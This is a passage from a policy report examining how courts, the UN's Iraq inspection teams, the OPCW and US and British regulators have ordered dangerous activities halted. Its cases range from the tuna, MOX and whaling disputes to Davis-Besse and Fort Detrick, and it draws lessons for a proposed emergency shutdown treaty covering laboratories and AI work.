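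The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled four weeks later in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999). Both sides agreed that the stock was at its lowest level ever but disagreed about almost everything else. One judge noted in a separate opinion that eminent scientists had flatly contradicted each other on several critical questions. The majority admitted that it could not settle the science, but held that the parties should act with "prudence and caution". By 18 votes to 4 it held the three countries to their last agreed quotas of 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. By 20 votes to 2 it barred experimental fishing unless the other countries agreed or the catch counted against the quota, so Japan could continue its research but could not use it to catch extra fish without their consent.

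Japan had already promised to end that year's programme by 31 August, four days after the order. Judge Budislav Vukas, who voted against every measure, thought the case was not urgent. The majority replied in effect that Japan had made no promise about the programmes planned for 2000 and 2001, and that commercial fishing would go on.

Japan appears to have run no further experimental programme on its own while the order was in force. But on 4 August 2000 the arbitrators decided by four votes to one that they had no jurisdiction, because the three countries' own tuna treaty left disputes to be settled by methods that all of them accepted. They revoked the order, which had lasted a little over eleven months. An order to limit work depends on accurate measurement of that work, and later evidence cast doubt on how much tuna Japan had really caught. In 2006 reviews for the three countries' fisheries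 commission suggested that Japanese catches had far exceeded the reported figures for many years. Japan disputed the scale but accepted a cut in its quota to 3,000 tonnes.

The second case was about a factory at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea coast of England, that would make mixed-oxide (MOX) nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. The British government authorised the plant in October 2001, and on 9 November Ireland asked the tribunal to block it before plutonium went into the plant around 20 December. Ireland feared accidents, terrorist attacks and radioactive discharges into the Irish Sea. It argued that starting the plant would be almost impossible to reverse, because plutonium would contaminate the equipment. The United Kingdom replied that the risk of pollution was "infinitesimally small".

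On 3 December 2001, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea refused Ireland's request to stop the United Kingdom from opening the MOX plant, which then opened on schedule. According to the tribunal's *Order in the MOX Plant Case* (2001), the dispute stemmed from the authorisation to open the plant, but the ruling depended on whether serious harm to the sea, or action damaging either side's rights, was "likely" in the few weeks before the arbitrators took office. The United Kingdom had promised in court that the plant would cause no extra shipments of radioactive material by sea, and that there would be no fuel exports before October 2002. The judges recorded these promises and unanimously ordered both governments to exchange information, monitor the risks and work out ways to prevent pollution.

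The main difference between the two cases was the timing of the harm. In the fishing case, boats would keep taking fish from a depleted stock throughout the months before the arbitrators met, and Japan's promise covered only the first few days. In the MOX case, Ireland could not show that a new plant was likely to do serious harm in its first few weeks, and the British promises covered the whole waiting period. Both cases involved plenty of scientific uncertainty, so it did not decide either one.

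This is a sensible test for a court that expects other judges to take over soon, but it would work badly for rare disasters. Suppose a facility has a 12 per cent chance of a serious accident in the coming year. If the risk is constant, the chance of an accident in the next two months is

1 − 0.88^(1/6) ≈ 2 per cent.

Closing the influenza laboratory was worth its cost if the chance of harm was above 0.4 per cent. Few people would call a 0.4 per cent chance "likely", so a court using the MOX test would probably refuse to act. An emergency body would need a test that weighs the size of the possible harm as well as its probability.

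Ireland never got a ruling on whether the plant was lawful. In 2006 the European Court of Justice held that Ireland should have brought the dispute to it, and Ireland later dropped the case. The plant had made far less fuel than planned, and it closed for commercial reasons after the 2011 Fukushima accident put its Japanese orders in doubt.

### The end of a whaling programme

The International Court of Justice ended a government research programme in 2014 after finding that the programme was not really for research. Commercial whaling had stopped under an international moratorium in the 1980s, but the whaling treaty of 1946 still allowed governments to issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan used this exception for an Antarctic programme called JARPA II, which sold the meat. Australia took Japan to court in May 2010. Both countries had earlier filed declarations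 accepting the court's jurisdiction, so Japan could not refuse to take part.

The judges asked whether the programme's design and methods were reasonable for the aims Japan had given it, and avoided ruling on what makes good science. Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Over the programme's first several seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in total, but did not change its aims to match. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005 but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on the results. Japan's own expert witness conceded that its scientists had not always explained clearly how they chose their sample sizes. On 31 March 2014 the court held by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were unlawful, and ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more under that programme.

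The judges tested Japan's programme against its own stated purpose, so they did not need to know more about whale biology than Japan's scientists. Any body that may have to halt research could use the same method, but it shows only whether research is what its sponsors say it is. The influenza experiment might be excellent science with a clear aim and still be too dangerous to continue.

Australia's case against Japan took three years and ten months. Australia did not ask for provisional measures, and Japan killed nearly 800 more minke whales in the four Antarctic seasons that began while the case was pending.

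Japan accepted the judgment and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In October 2015 it excluded disputes about research on marine life from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, so no country could bring the same kind of case against it there again. That December its ships returned to the Antarctic under a new programme. The target of 333 minke whales a year was smaller than before, which was a real concession. Japan argued that the judgment applied only to the old programme and that it had designed the new one to meet the court's criticisms.

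At the end of 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the whaling treaty. Outside the treaty, it could no longer rely on the research exception to hunt in the Antarctic. It stopped hunting there five years after the judgment, but mostly because it had chosen to return to open commercial whaling in its own waters, which began in July 2019.

### Why some orders worked

| Case | Who decided | Evidence | Time to decide | Result |
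|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed protest, 2023 | One official | The company's letters and recordings | Under 2.5 days | Greenpeace refused to comply |
| Lingen, 1990 | European Commission | Facts the company admitted | 11 weeks | The company complied and sued |
| Bluefin tuna, 1999 | Law of the Sea tribunal | Disputed science, but an agreed low stock | 4 weeks | Experimental fishing stopped; true catches are uncertain |
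| MOX plant, 2001 | Law of the Sea tribunal | Disputed risk | 3.5 weeks | No halt; the plant opened |
| Antarctic whaling, 2014 | International Court of Justice | The programme's own aims and results | 3 years 10 months | The programme ended; another began in 2015 |

Only Lodge's decision came fast enough to deal with an emergency such as a failing filter, but it had the weakest legal force. He could act within days because he worked alone and heard the evidence only briefly, which also gave others reason to doubt him. A fast decision can have more legal force, however. If NORI's own equipment had been leaking, Lodge could have used the same procedure against NORI, which had agreed to it by contract.

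All the orders that worked were issued to parties that had consented in advance. Advanced Nuclear Fuels operated under a treaty that bound it directly, and Japan had accepted both courts' authority before either dispute began. Greenpeace had signed no such agreement. A shutdown treaty could get consent from laboratories the way the Seabed Authority gets it from mining companies, by requiring them to accept emergency orders and provide a financial guarantee before they start work. The Authority can require this because it controls access to the minerals. For a laboratory, the national government would have to make the agreement a condition of its licence.

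Each of the effective orders also dealt with one activity and a harm that outsiders could check. Inspectors can count kilograms of uranium or tonnes of tuna, and a breach is fairly easy to prove if the records are honest. Governments probably accepted these powers because they could predict how far an order might go.

States and companies that have accepted an international body's authority can also try to limit or avoid it later. Japan narrowed its acceptance of the International Court of Justice after losing one case. NORI's parent, The Metals Company, has looked for a way around the Seabed Authority. In 2025 its US subsidiary applied to the United States for permission to mine part of the area that the company explores under the Authority's licence, as Creamer Media reported in *Seabed regulators will scrutinise mining firms seeking US licences*. The United States has never joined the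 Law of the Sea convention, and the Authority cannot order the US government to refuse the permit, though it can threaten the company's contracts.

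## Closing weapons facilities by compulsion in Iraq

The Seabed Authority and Euratom can give orders only to those who have accepted their rules, but in Iraq two international teams closed sites that the government wanted to keep. Between 1991 and 1998, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and the IAEA's Action Team with the nuclear programme. Both teams had extraordinary powers because Iraq had just lost a war.

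### The terms of the ceasefire

A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in February 1991. On 3 April the UN Security Council, acting under Chapter VII, set the terms of a formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687* (1991). Twelve members voted for it, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq had to accept the destruction, removal or "rendering harmless" of its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km and any nuclear weapons work. The order covered "all research, development, support and manufacturing facilities" as well as the weapons, so inspectors could close a laboratory that had never produced a usable weapon.

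Iraq had 15 days to declare what it had and where. UNSCOM could then inspect those sites and any others it designated, including nuclear ones. The Council also kept its 1990 trade ban in place, and would let Iraq export oil freely again only after it agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. The ceasefire took effect once Iraq accepted these terms. Iraq formally consented within days, but the alternative was more war.

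Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer and former deputy leader of the Action Team, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that UNSCOM thought the inspections might take as little as 90 days. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA already knew. Inspectors soon found tonnes of undeclared nuclear material.

In August 1991 the UN Security Council responded with *resolution 707*, which demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to sites, equipment and records. It also ordered Iraq to halt all nuclear activities, except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry, until it had complied fully.

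Inspectors could arrive unannounced and take documents away. They drove themselves and did not have to say where they were going, although Iraqi cars followed them and radioed their direction ahead. Iraq had no right to choose their nationality or equipment. Another resolution, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, made Iraq liable for the cost of destroying its own weapons.

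### Al Atheer, 1991–92

Before the war the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. It knew little about anything else, according to Thorne (1992), a former member of the Action Team. It later found the main weapons site through captured papers. *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (IAEA, 1992) describes how a team searched a design office in Baghdad on 23 September 1991. Iraqi officials took back by force the documents the team had collected, and returned only some of them that night. The team then searched the headquarters of the secret weapons project and refused to give up what it found there. Iraq held the inspectors in the parking lot for four days before letting them leave with a selection of the papers.

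The documents proved that Iraq had been trying to design a nuclear weapon. In October the next team identified Al Atheer as the main development site. Iraqi officials now admitted the programme existed but said nobody had decided to build a bomb. A November inspection, which the UN reported to the Security Council, found further evidence of a large and complete programme of weapons studies.

The IAEA decided which buildings and equipment to destroy, and Iraq supplied all the workers, machinery and materials. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Photos of the Destruction of al-Atheer* (1992) shows explosions at the site on 13 and 14 April 1992. Three more buildings, with a floor area of about 11,000 square metres, had been destroyed by 4 June. The whole process was finished less than eight months after the site was identified. The IAEA wrote that it could not fault Iraq's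 co-operation in the demolition, even though Iraq was still refusing to name its foreign suppliers.

Kelley thinks the Action Team destroyed some things too soon. Its members feared the inspections might end early, so they broke up equipment before anyone had studied it properly. Analysts could no longer trace how Iraq's designs for gas centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) had developed, or find out what experiments had taken place in some buildings. When the team later asked about destroyed items, Iraqi officials often replied that the inspectors ought to know what they had destroyed.

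### Al Hakam, 1991–96

Iraq described Al Hakam, a large plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad, as an animal feed factory. Early on, inspectors found equipment that could also have made weapons, but no conclusive evidence that anyone had used it that way, according to the UN (2003). UNSCOM monitored the plant and traced Iraq's imports, which included far more of the nutrient used to grow bacteria than Iraqi hospitals could have needed.

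In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had built Al Hakam to develop, make, store and test biological weapons. It later declared that the plant had produced about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990. UNSCOM then used the records it had collected over several years to decide what to destroy.

The demolition took a little over a month in May and June 1996, and nobody was hurt. According to the UN (1996), Iraqi workers blew up about 20 large buildings while 20 specialists from seven countries supervised. The workers also smashed several hundred pieces of equipment and set them in concrete. They left the roads intact so that inspectors could return and check that nobody was rebuilding.

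| | Al Atheer | Al Hakam |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | IAEA, under Resolution 687 | UNSCOM, under Resolution 687 |
| Who did the physical work | Iraqi workers, with IAEA supervisors | Iraqi workers, with 20 UNSCOM supervisors |
| Demolition | April to June 1992 | May to June 1996 |
| Total time | Under 8 months from identification | Nearly 5 years from the first inspection |

Most of the time it took to close Al Hakam was spent finding out what the plant was for, which Iraq did not admit until July 1995. At Al Atheer, the inspectors knew the site's purpose by October 1991, but demolition did not begin until April 1992. Demolition took two months or less at both sites.

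### An order with no appeal

Iraq sometimes argued against destruction on practical grounds. In February 1992 Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, sent Iraq a list of missile-making equipment and buildings to destroy. Letters in the UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992) show that Iraq wanted to convert them instead. It proposed to make fuel tanks and rubber insulation for the oil industry, explosives for quarries and road-building, and missiles with a permitted range of 100 km. Iraq asked why it should destroy a machine that engineers could permanently alter so that it could not make banned weapons.

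This was a reasonable question, and a court reviewing an ordinary shutdown would probably have wanted an answer. Ekéus had set aside a second list of items that Iraq might be able to reuse, but he would not decide on them until Iraq accepted long-term monitoring. He called his decision on the first list "final" and told the chief inspector to allow no exceptions. Iraq had no judge to appeal to, and it gave way in March after the Security Council backed him. His caution was understandable, because Iraq was still hiding a great deal and could have used a factory for legal short-range missiles to start making longer-range ones.

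By the end, UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and more than 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make them. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, counts 16 buildings related to nuclear weapons and 11 related to missiles as destroyed, along with the whole of Al Hakam. The IAEA had all of Iraq's weapon-usable nuclear material flown out of the country.

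### Obstruction

Iraq rarely refused inspections outright. More often it hid things, delayed, and bargained over the details of access. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq declared 48 operational missiles in 1991 but kept back 85, and it declared no biological weapons. In March 1992 it admitted to having kept some weapons but claimed to have secretly destroyed them the previous summer. Iraq also said at first that it had done only laboratory research on the nerve agent VX. After UNSCOM found evidence of much more, Iraq declared in 1996 that it had made 3.9 tonnes, according to the UN's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005).

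UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that in September 1991 Iraq blocked the first team that planned to use helicopters. The two sides took several years to agree on the flights, and the inspectors had to file their routes in advance, so they lost any chance of surprise.

Most visits went smoothly, even in bad years. In the six months to October 1997, visiting teams inspected more than 170 sites and resident teams made over 700 inspections, most of them without hindrance, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. Yet Iraq kept inspectors out of three sites within five days that autumn. At the end of October it banned American inspectors, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraqi Violations of UN Resolutions since the Gulf War* (1997). A high rate of successful visits is weak evidence of compliance, because a government with something to hide needs to block only a few.

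Iraq also had less and less reason to co-operate. As early as June 1992, Iraqi officials told the IAEA that their help had done nothing to ease the trade sanctions. Senior American officials later suggested that the sanctions would stay as long as Saddam Hussein ruled, whatever the inspectors found. The sanctions caused great hardship for ordinary Iraqis, and their government could not be sure that full disclosure would end them.

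### Inspectors and spies

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it was partly right. Neither team had its own intelligence service, so both relied on governments for tips, photographs and experts. From 1992, one of the Action Team's two deputy leaders was always an American on loan from a US nuclear laboratory and the intelligence community, according to Kelley, who was the first of them. Western intelligence officers briefed inspectors in Bahrain on their way into Iraq and questioned them on their way out. The five permanent members of the Security Council routinely received the Action Team's daily reports and photographs.

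In March 1999 the Washington Post reported a more serious abuse. US agents had hidden equipment in the remote camera system UNSCOM used to monitor Iraqi factories, in order to intercept Iraqi military communications. They had done this for about three years without telling UNSCOM.

Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had replaced Ekéus in 1997, denied that UNSCOM had spied for any government. Its members argued that they could not find hidden weapons without foreign intelligence. UNSCOM had itself listened in on the Iraqi security units that protected Saddam Hussein, because those units were moving and hiding weapons material. This is a fair defence of UNSCOM's own eavesdropping, but not of an operation that its leaders knew nothing about. Ekéus said in 2002 that the United States had tried to use the inspections to learn about Saddam Hussein's movements.

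*The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998) describes how Iraq limited the IAEA from August 1998 to monitoring declared sites and taking environmental samples. Iraq stopped working with UNSCOM altogether in October, then backed down in November under the threat of bombing. On 15 December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not co-operating fully. The next day the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes without a new vote in the Security Council.

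The IAEA says it withdrew its staff because UNSCOM was leaving and military action was imminent, according to a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Kelley, however, writes that Iraq threw the inspectors out. Iraq then refused to let them back for almost four years. The bombers' targets included the security organisations around Saddam Hussein, which the inspectors had spent years tracking.

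In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees, not staff on loan from governments as UNSCOM's had been. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but should expect none in return.

### What the inspectors had achieved

UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002 and stayed until just before the American-led invasion of March 2003. It found some old munitions and had Iraq destroy about seventy missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Kelley reports that the IAEA team working alongside UNMOVIC found no nuclear programme.

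After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country without anyone's permission. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year. It also concluded that the demolition of Al Hakam had made Iraq give up its ambition to obtain advanced biological weapons quickly. The inspectors had therefore achieved far more than most governments believed in 2002, although they had missed several thousand old chemical munitions, many of them corroded, that American troops later found. The Survey Group also thought Saddam Hussein meant to rebuild some of his programmes once sanctions ended.

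Iraq had destroyed much of the weapons stock itself, probably because it expected the inspectors to find it. But it did so in secret and kept few usable records, so it could not later prove that the weapons were gone. Part of the case for the 2003 invasion rested on weapons that Iraq had destroyed twelve years earlier. A company that receives a halt order might also be tempted to clean up in secret. The order should therefore forbid the operator to destroy anything until an inspector has recorded it, unless waiting would be dangerous.

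In 1998 the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq could still make weapon-usable nuclear material, but added that it could not rule out hidden documents or small parts. It also could not guarantee that it would detect "computer-based weaponisation studies", a limit that would matter even more for AI models.

### Syria disables its own plants

In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. The next month, Syria's government agreed to give up its chemical weapons, and it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a plan negotiated by Russia and the United States. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council set a timetable, and the Security Council made it binding in Resolution 2118. If Syria broke the agreement, the Security Council would impose measures under Chapter VII, although Russia could still veto them.

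Inspectors arrived in Syria on 1 October, during the civil war. Five days later, Syrian personnel began cutting up bombs, warheads and mixing equipment with torches and angle grinders while the inspectors watched. By 31 October, the OPCW had reported that Syria had disabled the essential equipment at all its declared production and filling plants. The inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 declared sites, but fighting made the other two too dangerous to reach.

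Disabling the plants took less than five weeks from the Security Council's vote. Moving about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of the country took until June 2014, several months longer than planned, and Syria finished demolishing or sealing the buildings only in 2018. This order of work suits an emergency because cutting a few essential parts stopped production almost at once, and the slower, more expensive work could follow.

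The speed depended on Syria's own list of sites, which was incomplete. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint UN and OPCW inquiry held the Syrian government responsible. A few weeks after the inquiry reported, Russia vetoed its renewal. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that there could be more than 100 further sites to examine.

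### What could work without a war

The inspectors' broadest powers in Iraq depended on its defeat. A government that has not lost a war is very unlikely to let foreigners search any building, seize its papers and blow up its factories. It also helped that the trade ban was already in force in 1991 and that no permanent member of the Security Council wanted to protect Iraq. By 1998 Russia, China and France were much less willing to support the inspections, and the inspectors' powers were far less effective even though the resolutions had not changed. Syria agreed to disarm without being defeated, but only under a credible threat of force and with a powerful ally that wanted a deal.

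The way the teams carried out the closures would be easier to copy. In both countries the host state used its own workers to do the dismantling, and a small group of foreign specialists checked the results. The same approach would suit the influenza laboratory, where the company's technicians could shut down the experiment and two or three outside engineers could confirm that it was safe. They should disable as little as possible at first, because the technician may have been wrong about the filter and demolition is irreversible.

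An international body could also follow UNMOVIC's staffing rules from the start and employ its inspectors directly. After UNSCOM, companies have good reason to fear that an inspector on loan from a rival country will take their secrets home, and governments cannot easily dismiss that fear as an excuse. Direct employment would not stop every leak, but it would make clear whom the inspectors work for.

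A halt order should state what the laboratory must do to reopen, and the body that issued it should have to lift it once inspectors confirm the work is done. Iraq never had that assurance, because any permanent member of the Security Council could veto an end to the sanctions.

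## How national regulators stop a reactor or a laboratory

Someone with power under national law would usually have to carry out orders made under a shutdown treaty, because the treaty would not be backed by a military defeat or a ceasefire. Regulators in the United States and Britain can already stop a reactor or a laboratory, sometimes within hours. These powers are older and better tested than any national power over AI systems, but regulators have sometimes hesitated to use them.

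### Three ways to give the order

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's civilian reactors. Section 2.202 of its rules, which the US government's online collection of regulations publishes as the eCFR's *Orders*, sets out the procedure:

1. The NRC serves an order that gives the violations, "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts behind it and says what must happen.
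2. The order can take effect immediately if the NRC finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that a violation was wilful. The NRC must give its reasons.
3. The company normally has 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing.
4. The company can also ask a hearing officer to lift the immediate effect, on the ground that the order rests on suspicion or error. NRC staff must reply within five days and show that they have adequate evidence.

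When a company asks a hearing officer to lift a shutdown order from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the officer cannot suspend the order while considering the request. Even if the officer sides with the company, the order stays in force until the NRC's commissioners decide otherwise. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant did not restart until 1989.

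In Britain a single inspector can stop work on the spot with a prohibition notice. Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the inspector needs only to believe that an activity risks serious personal injury, even if the company has broken no law. The notice identifies the cause of the risk and bans the activity until the company fixes that cause. Ignoring the notice is a crime. The company has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, but an immediate notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. Notes to the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* show that these powers also cover contained work with genetically modified organisms, so an inspector could serve a notice on the influenza laboratory if it were in Britain.

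The UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018) dealt with a notice that turned out to be mistaken. In April 2013 inspectors visited an offshore installation and decided that corrosion had made the stairs and gratings around its helicopter deck unsafe. One tested a panel by hitting it with a fire axe. Chevron later removed the metalwork and had it tested, and everything passed the British strength standard except the panel the inspector had damaged. The inspector argued that the tribunal should ignore these results because he could not have known them when he served the notice.

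All five judges disagreed. They held that a tribunal must decide whether the risk existed at the time, using all the evidence available to it, including evidence that emerged later. But they added that cancelling a notice does not imply criticism of the inspector, who may have been fully justified in acting. Lady Black, who wrote the judgment, thought inspectors might feel freer to act if they knew a tribunal could correct their mistakes. This is a good way to review any halt order, because it lets a company clear its name without punishing an official for a reasonable false alarm.

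The British system's one serious flaw in an emergency is that an inspector apparently cannot withdraw an immediate notice, even after seeing proof that there was no danger, so the company has to appeal. In Chevron's case, the test report was not ready until March 2014, and the case ended almost five years after the inspection.

The United States controls its most dangerous pathogens through registration. A laboratory cannot hold "select agents", such as Ebola viruses or the anthrax bacterium, without a certificate that covers a specific place and specific agents and activities. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the system. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, inspectors can arrive without notice, and officials can suspend a certificate if the laboratory breaks the rules or if suspension is "necessary to protect public health and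 safety". The laboratory must then immediately stop using the agents, secure them against theft, loss or release, and follow instructions on what to do with them.

A suspension does not affect work on germs outside the list. But it requires the laboratory to secure the listed pathogens as well as stop work on them, which makes the laboratory safer than an order to stop work alone would. US laboratories must also give staff the details of a government hotline that takes anonymous reports, so the technician in the influenza case would have more protection in the US than under the WHO's rules.

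| | NRC order | British prohibition notice | US registration suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for immediate action | Public health, safety or interest, or a wilful violation | An inspector's opinion that there is a risk of serious injury | Broken rules, or a need to protect public health and safety |
| First review | NRC hearing officer | Employment tribunal | US health secretary |
| During a challenge | Stays in force | Stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it | The rules do not say |

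The gap in the last column is odd, since the same rules state that a permanent revocation stays in force during an appeal. A treaty should specify whether temporary orders do too, because they would be the most common orders under it.

### The order that the NRC did not issue

In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio but did not issue it. At similar plants, inspectors had found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a tube broke off, cooling water would escape. In August the NRC asked the operators of the plants most at risk to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March.

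*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that the evidence of a problem at Davis-Besse was strong but indirect. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. NRC officials thought they needed direct proof of a leak to close the plant for breaking the rule against leaks, but they could not get that proof while the plant was running. They therefore drafted an order based instead on a potentially hazardous condition and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November.

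At the end of November the NRC asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to avoid the order. The next day the company offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a tube broke. The NRC accepted. One official later called the measures "window dressing", and the operator turned out to have other duties as well.

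The NRC had also estimated the risk of waiting. It put the chance that a tube would fail and cause a loss of coolant at 0.02 a year, and the chance that this would damage the reactor core at 0.0027. Multiplying them gives

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054,

or about 1 in 18,500 a year. The NRC put the added risk from seven more weeks of operation at about 1 in 200,000, although a simple proportion gives something nearer 1 in 140,000. According to GAO, even this estimate was above the level that the agency generally accepted. It was also too low, because it left out the possibility that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, was corroding the lid.

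On 7 March 2002 FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid had eaten through about six inches of steel to a thin inner lining, which was bulging and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had failed, only the emergency cooling systems could have prevented a meltdown. The NRC did not let the reactor restart for two years.

The NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, reported in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The report also found that the agency seemed to have informally adopted an unreasonably high standard, requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, rejected both findings on behalf of the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He wrote that the staff had unanimously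 found no safety concern significant enough to rule out the extra weeks. The cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, and he thought it unfair to blame them for corrosion they did not know about. GAO found no records that could confirm or refute the financial motive.

Meserve had a fair point about the cracks, but the inspection was meant to find problems the staff did not know about. The staff accepted a delay after calculating the danger from one fault, while a worse fault was developing a few inches away. A body that decides whether to halt work should assume that its estimate omits something, especially when the evidence is inside the building. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC disagreed.

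FirstEnergy had also misled the regulator. In 2006 its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements about earlier inspections. The NRC had been slow to act against the reactor, but it made its ban on a former employee effective immediately. In January 2006 it barred David Geisen, who had worked at Davis-Besse, from the nuclear industry for five years, according to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015). A hearing board lifted the ban in 2009, after more than three and a half years, which was too late to help him much.

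### Two closures at Fort Detrick

In July 2019 the CDC halted work with select agents at the US Army's main biological defence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. A flood in May 2018 had ruined the steam plant that sterilised the laboratory's wastewater, and the army had replaced it with a chemical system that leaked and had mechanical faults. Inspectors also found that staff training had gaps and that some workers ignored safety rules. One had partly entered a room several times without breathing protection while colleagues worked on a monkey. The army said that no pathogen had escaped.

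The CDC let the laboratory resume some work in November 2019 and restored full operations in late March 2020, a little over eight months after the halt. Restarting a few projects first probably made it easier to check that the repairs and new training worked. But the laboratory tests vaccines and treatments, and it was still under restrictions when COVID-19 reached the United States, a drawback of the closure that few people would have considered in July 2019.

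The CDC initially withheld its detailed reasons for closing the laboratory at Fort Detrick, citing national security. Chinese officials later used the closure to suggest, without evidence, that COVID-19 had come from there. An international body that closed a laboratory would face similar rumours, so it should publish at least a short account of the fault and of anything that escaped.

On 29 April 2025 the US government stopped research at the Integrated Research Facility, a civilian laboratory of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that studied viruses such as Ebola. The health department blamed problems among contract staff that had weakened the safety culture. According to press reports, one worker had made a hole in another's protective equipment. Officials locked the freezers, put the director on leave and let in only essential staff, but gave no date for reopening. Because the government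 owned the laboratory, it could close it by instructing its own managers, as the international authority proposed in 1946 could have done at its own plants.

Six days later President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or contagious in certain ways, at least until officials had written a new safety policy. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for writing it. In July the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis.

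A funding agency can cut off money quickly through its existing grants and contracts, but this stops well-run laboratories along with dangerous ones. It also would not stop the influenza company if it paid for its own experiments, though the order did ask officials to propose ways of covering privately funded research.

### Why stopping is dangerous too

A nuclear reactor goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. A common approximation for the heat, as a share of the reactor's full thermal power, is

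P / P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where t is the number of seconds since the shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat and has run for a year would still produce about 32 megawatts an hour after shutdown, 14 after a day and nearly 8 after a week. The heat on the first day or so is enough to boil away roughly 500 tonnes of water a day.

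The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. Their fuel melted because the tsunami then knocked out power to the cooling systems. An order to stop the reactors would have changed nothing, since they had already stopped. A useful order would require the operator to keep the fuel cool, maintain backup power and report temperatures until the regulator was satisfied.

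The influenza laboratory has no such heat, but its fans, freezers and animal care would have to continue through any halt. Without power, the air pressure inside would not stay below the pressure outside, and contaminated air could leak out. Waste from the last experiments would still need sterilising, the step that failed at Fort Detrick.

A safe order would first ban new experimental infections and risky procedures, while staff cared for the animals and checked the exhaust filter. If the exhaust system had failed, they might have to seal a room, move its air through a backup filter and decontaminate the room before anyone made repairs. Staff should count the stored samples before and after the halt, because a hurried closure makes it easier to steal one.

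For a laboratory, the visiting team would need a ventilation engineer, a laboratory safety specialist, a vet and someone who could check the virus inventory. It should bring its own calibrated pressure gauges and suitable protective equipment. For a reactor, the team would need people who understood the design. They could check the operators' work, but the plant's own licensed operators would have to stay at the controls because the visitors would not be familiar with that reactor.

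Inspectors can also cause damage, as happened with the axe at Chevron's installation. Section 20 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires a British inspector to consult suitable people about the dangers before dismantling or testing a suspect item. It also lets the inspector order that part of a building be left undisturbed. Both rules would suit a laboratory where a broken filter may be contaminated and is also the main evidence.

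### Foreign experts and the national inspector

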